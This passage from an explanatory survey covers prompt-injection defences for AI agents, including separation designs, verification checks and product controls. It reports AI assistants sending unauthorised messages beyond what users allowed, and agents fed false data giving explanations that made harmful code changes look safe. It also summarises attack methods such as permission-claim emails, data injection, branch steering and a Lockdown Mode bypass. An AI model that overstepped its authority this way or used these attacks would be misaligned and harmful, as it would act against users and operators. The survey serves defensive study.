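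The proof is correct, but it applies only where two such situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that it doesn't show they exist in every deployment, and that a trusted check can remove the ambiguity. They expect the problem to become more common as agents become more autonomous, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

The theorem also allows the operator to choose the less harmful error. Suppose paying a false claim costs $80 and blocking a true one costs $8 in staff time. Paying every claim is cheaper than blocking every claim if fewer than one in eleven are false. But that share may rise once people learn that the assistant pays without checking. Wrongly sending the salary file once could do far more harm than many wrong refusals, so the assistant should refuse to send it unless it can verify the request.

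### How readily models accept false claims

To test filters against false claims, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian created 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the sender claimed that the user's assistant already had permission to act, for instance under a company policy. In the other, the sender made a neutral request, such as a note that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version used typical injection phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions.

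One test ran Meta's PromptGuard and its successor, Prompt Guard 2, on all 8,400 emails and measured the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hostile email a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the filters scored 0.43 and 0.59. The test covered only these two filters, which received the emails without the user's instructions and had been trained to detect a different kind of text. A better filter might do somewhat better, but it couldn't determine from the email alone what the user had authorised.

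Training a model to resist injections didn't help either. When the user had asked only for something like a summary, Llama 3.3 70B wrongly replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission and 49.8% of the neutral ones. MetaSecAlign, the version of Llama trained to ignore injections, wrongly replied to 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim of permission made little difference for either model, so this test mainly shows that both replied too often. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that MetaSecAlign's training may have conflicted with the operator's instructions, which allowed the assistant to send mail when appropriate.

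In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to deceive an assistant running on the same model. For each of 150 scenarios, it made three separate series of up to 15 attempts, using earlier failures in the series to revise the email. At least one attempt got the assistant to send unauthorised mail in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common method was to make the permission look as if the user had written it earlier.

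The 96.7% figure counts a scenario as a success for the attacker if any of up to 45 emails worked. The first email alone succeeded in 61.4% of cases, so persistence explains only part of the result. The attacker also benefited from knowing the assistant's instructions, which were to send mail directly without asking the user. An assistant that had to ask first might have done better.

The best of these emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding in 63.3% of cases against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, attacks written for one model had worked on others in only 12% of trials. One possible reason is that a believable lie depends less on the peculiarities of a particular model.

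Models can also exceed their authority when nobody is trying to deceive them. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague's email asked the model to do an internal task that the user had authorised and also to message an outsider, which the user had not authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6% of these scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Software that held every outside message for approval would have stopped the messages that GPT-5.2 still sent.

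Past requests helped the models work out what the user had authorised. In 300 scenarios, a colleague asked for something the user had not authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 29.9% of cases when this was the colleague's first request, but in 7.0% when it followed a series of legitimate ones. The rate fell less for Gemini 3 Pro, from 32.2% to 24.2%, and for GPT-5.4, from 36.2% to 24.5%. An attacker who can influence the early requests may be able to use them to make a later one look normal.

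These experiments show that models often misjudge who has authorised what. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian didn't test CaMeL or a similar design, so their claim that isolation would block useful work rests on argument.

### Checking a claim outside the email

The best reply to the impossibility argument is that an assistant can check some claims without relying on the text that makes them. For a refund, the software could look up the email's request number in the finance system. It would pay only if the department head had approved that amount for that employee, and only to the bank account already on file. A false claim of approval would then fail, and an honest employee would still get the refund automatically.

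| Check | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Someone with a particular key signed this exact text | Whether the text is true, or whether a thief has the key |
| Approval record | Someone with the right account approved the request | Whether the approver was deceived, or whether an unrecorded approval exists |
| Call to the user | The user wants the action now | Facts that the user doesn't know |

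The check has to use a source that the attacker can't control. If the assistant can edit approval records, a hostile email might get it to create a false approval. Similarly, a call to verify a new bank account has to go to a number the company already has, not one given in the email.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge such checks but reply that each covers only some claims, while an attacker can invent an unlimited variety. This matters less if the operator sets the software to pay only when it finds a matching record, because the software then doesn't need to disprove every story. An honest employee whose manager approved the refund in conversation will have to ask the manager to record the approval, as many companies already require when a human clerk makes the payment.

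Some claims can't be checked against a database, such as a claim that a client will leave unless the assistant replies today. The assistant also can't look up whether keeping the client justifies sharing a confidential price list. It can ask the user, but users who get too many questions stop reading them carefully. For such decisions, the operator has to accept some mistakes or give up some automation.

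### What separation does not stop

Even when separation works as intended, an attacker can still cause harm without adding a forbidden action.

An attacker can still do harm by deceiving the user. If the assistant summarises an email that falsely gives a new bank account for the landlord, the user may send the rent there themselves. The assistant only displays text, so no tool call breaks a policy. Showing the sender's verified address beside the summary could help, but the user would have to notice it.

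An attacker can also corrupt the facts an agent uses. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines text that imitates trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender or the result of an earlier tool call. The agent continues with the user's task but uses the attacker's information. For example, an agent that answers only messages from Alice might mistake part of a stranger's email for a separate message from her.

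When 108 such attacks were added to AgentDojo, they succeeded 49.1% of the time against an agent running GPT-5.2 with no added defence, compared with 0.2% for 935 ordinary injections. Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the 108. A model that checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request lowered the success rate only to 45.4%, because the actions usually did match.

In tests by Choi and colleagues, CaMeL's strict mode stopped all the attacks, while every other defence, including CaMeL with its normal policies, let at least 22.2% succeed. Strict mode also tracks when untrusted data determines whether a step runs, even if the step doesn't use that data directly. Choi and colleagues warn that tracking data closely enough to stop these attacks often makes an agent less useful.

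In a less demanding defence, the defender adds a secret random code to the names of the data fields, so that an attacker can't imitate them without guessing the code. In a separate test of six models on a common data format, this reduced the attack success rate from between 31.3% and 43.3% to at most 3.0%. It worked less well for the numbered buttons and links on web pages, where an attacker who guessed the code succeeded in 60% to 100% of cases. It also doesn't help when the information really comes from Alice but is false.

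A third kind of attack influences a choice that the user has left open. If the user asks the assistant to book the hotel with the best reviews, an attacker can post false reviews praising an expensive one. The assistant has permission to make that booking. A price limit would reduce the loss, but rules about permitted actions can't ensure that the reviews are true.

Data can also leak through a side channel, meaning something an outsider can observe that isn't part of any message. If a program opens a public web page once for each unpaid invoice in a private folder, the website's owner can learn how many unpaid invoices there are by counting the requests, even though the requests don't contain the invoices. FIDES permits some leaks of this kind.

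The protection depends on the policy, and detailed policies take a lot of work to write and maintain. Choi and colleagues know of no practical way to generate them automatically with high accuracy. For an assistant with many tools, the operator has to decide which data each tool may use and who may receive it, and review those decisions whenever a tool changes.

### Agents that have to change their plans

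Separation is easiest when the agent can plan a task before reading anything untrusted. A coding agent often can't, because it may have to read an error message to learn which file to open, or follow a stranger's documentation to install a component. If it ignored all instructions in such text, it couldn't do much of its work.

Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise a GitLab issue. The agent discovers that the issue depends on another one and decides to summarise both. This is useful, although text on the page has changed the agent's plan. They distinguish this change from a harmful injection by who wrote the text and how much it changes the task.

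They compare such changes to a web page loading extra programs while it runs. Browsers use fixed rules to limit what those programs can do, and the website's owner decides which ones to include. An agent usually has less information to go on, because the user hasn't listed the sources it may follow and the software may have no record of who wrote each instruction. A coding agent could trust a project's official documentation more than a public comment, but only if the software tracks where each piece of text came from.

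Browsing agents have another difficulty, because their next click depends on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL by having the privileged model write a plan with branches for many possible screens. A second model looks at the screen and answers questions such as whether a cookie notice is visible. Ordinary software uses the answers to choose between the branches, so text on the screen can't add a new branch.

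Plans written this way averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 on AgentDojo. The agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planning model again at each step.

Foerster and colleagues report that their design retained up to 57% of the performance of an unprotected frontier agent on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. That result was with five plans per task, counting a task as completed if any of them worked. With one plan, the design retained 28%. A user would get the higher performance only with a reliable way to pick the plan that works, and trying several on a real computer could have unwanted effects. Performance depended mainly on the planning model, so better models may reduce the loss.

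The design still allowed what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An advertisement could imitate a cookie notice, and an agent whose plan included closing such notices would click the advertisement and go to the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking another model for a second opinion, but attacks got past both. Even so, an attacker who wanted to redirect a bank transfer would have to find suitable steps in the plan and might have to deceive the agent several times.

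### What products had adopted by late 2026

ChatGPT, Chrome and OpenAI's coding agent Codex all restrict what a deceived agent can do by combining fixed limits with models that judge whether an action is safe. None relies on full separation of the kind CaMeL uses.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting for people at high risk of attack, such as executives and security teams. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June. It limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so no live request can carry data to an attacker. It also turns off deep research, file downloads and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks itself.

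OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* acknowledges that search results may be out of date or missing, and that an injection in a stored page or uploaded file can still cause a false answer. Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, and personal users can turn it off for a single chat. On company-managed accounts, connected apps may remain available, so administrators have to decide which to allow. OpenAI advises them to consider who can see the result of each action, since an app that writes something an attacker can read can leak data. It also says that most users don't need Lockdown Mode.

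A fixed limit can still contain a mistake. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that Check Point had found a way around Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT displayed previews of web code in a restricted area, but pop-up windows could escape the restrictions. Like the link-by-link leak from Claude, the bypass used a route that the designers had left open. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

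Chrome's design is more permissive because its agent has to visit live websites and act on them. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that the model that plans the agent's actions reads web pages, so it is vulnerable to injection. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, sees a description of each proposed action but not the page, and can veto the action. CaMeL partly inspired this design, but the critic's judgement is still probabilistic.

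Chrome also limits the agent to a list of websites for each task. Software enforces the list, but a model decides whether a new site is relevant enough to add. The first version left out the full design's separate list of sites that the agent could only read. Deterministic checks require web addresses that the model writes to be known public ones, and require the user to confirm before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information. Parker acknowledges that the limits can cause unnecessary friction and says that Google will adjust them.

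Berschadski (2026) says in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome's agent stops for human approval before completing a contract, making a payment or sending a mass email. Parker had written more cautiously that the agent "will try to pause" before such actions, and compared this check to Google's other safety classifiers. The protection may therefore depend on a model correctly classifying an action as important.

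The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI ask for approval by default before running shell commands. Choi and colleagues showed that this isn't always enough. They used false data to make each agent act as if it had already reviewed a harmful code change. The agents asked for approval before accepting the change, but their explanations made it look safe. A developer could have found the problem by reading the code separately, but the agent was meant to save that work.

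In Codex, developers can also restrict network access to a list of websites and certain kinds of request. OpenAI labels network access "Elevated Risk" and says developers may need it for tasks such as looking up documentation.

| Product | What fixed rules enforce | What still depends on a model or a person | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode | No live browsing, Agent Mode, deep research or file downloads | Accuracy of answers, and an administrator's choice of apps | Older search results and fewer features |
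| Chrome's agent | Only known public addresses when the model writes the address, and confirmation before listed sensitive sites | Whether a site is relevant and whether an action serves the user | Interruptions and some blocked tasks |
| Codex with restricted network access | Connections only to listed sites, using permitted kinds of request | The developer's choice of sites and approval of commands | No online documentation from sites that aren't listed |
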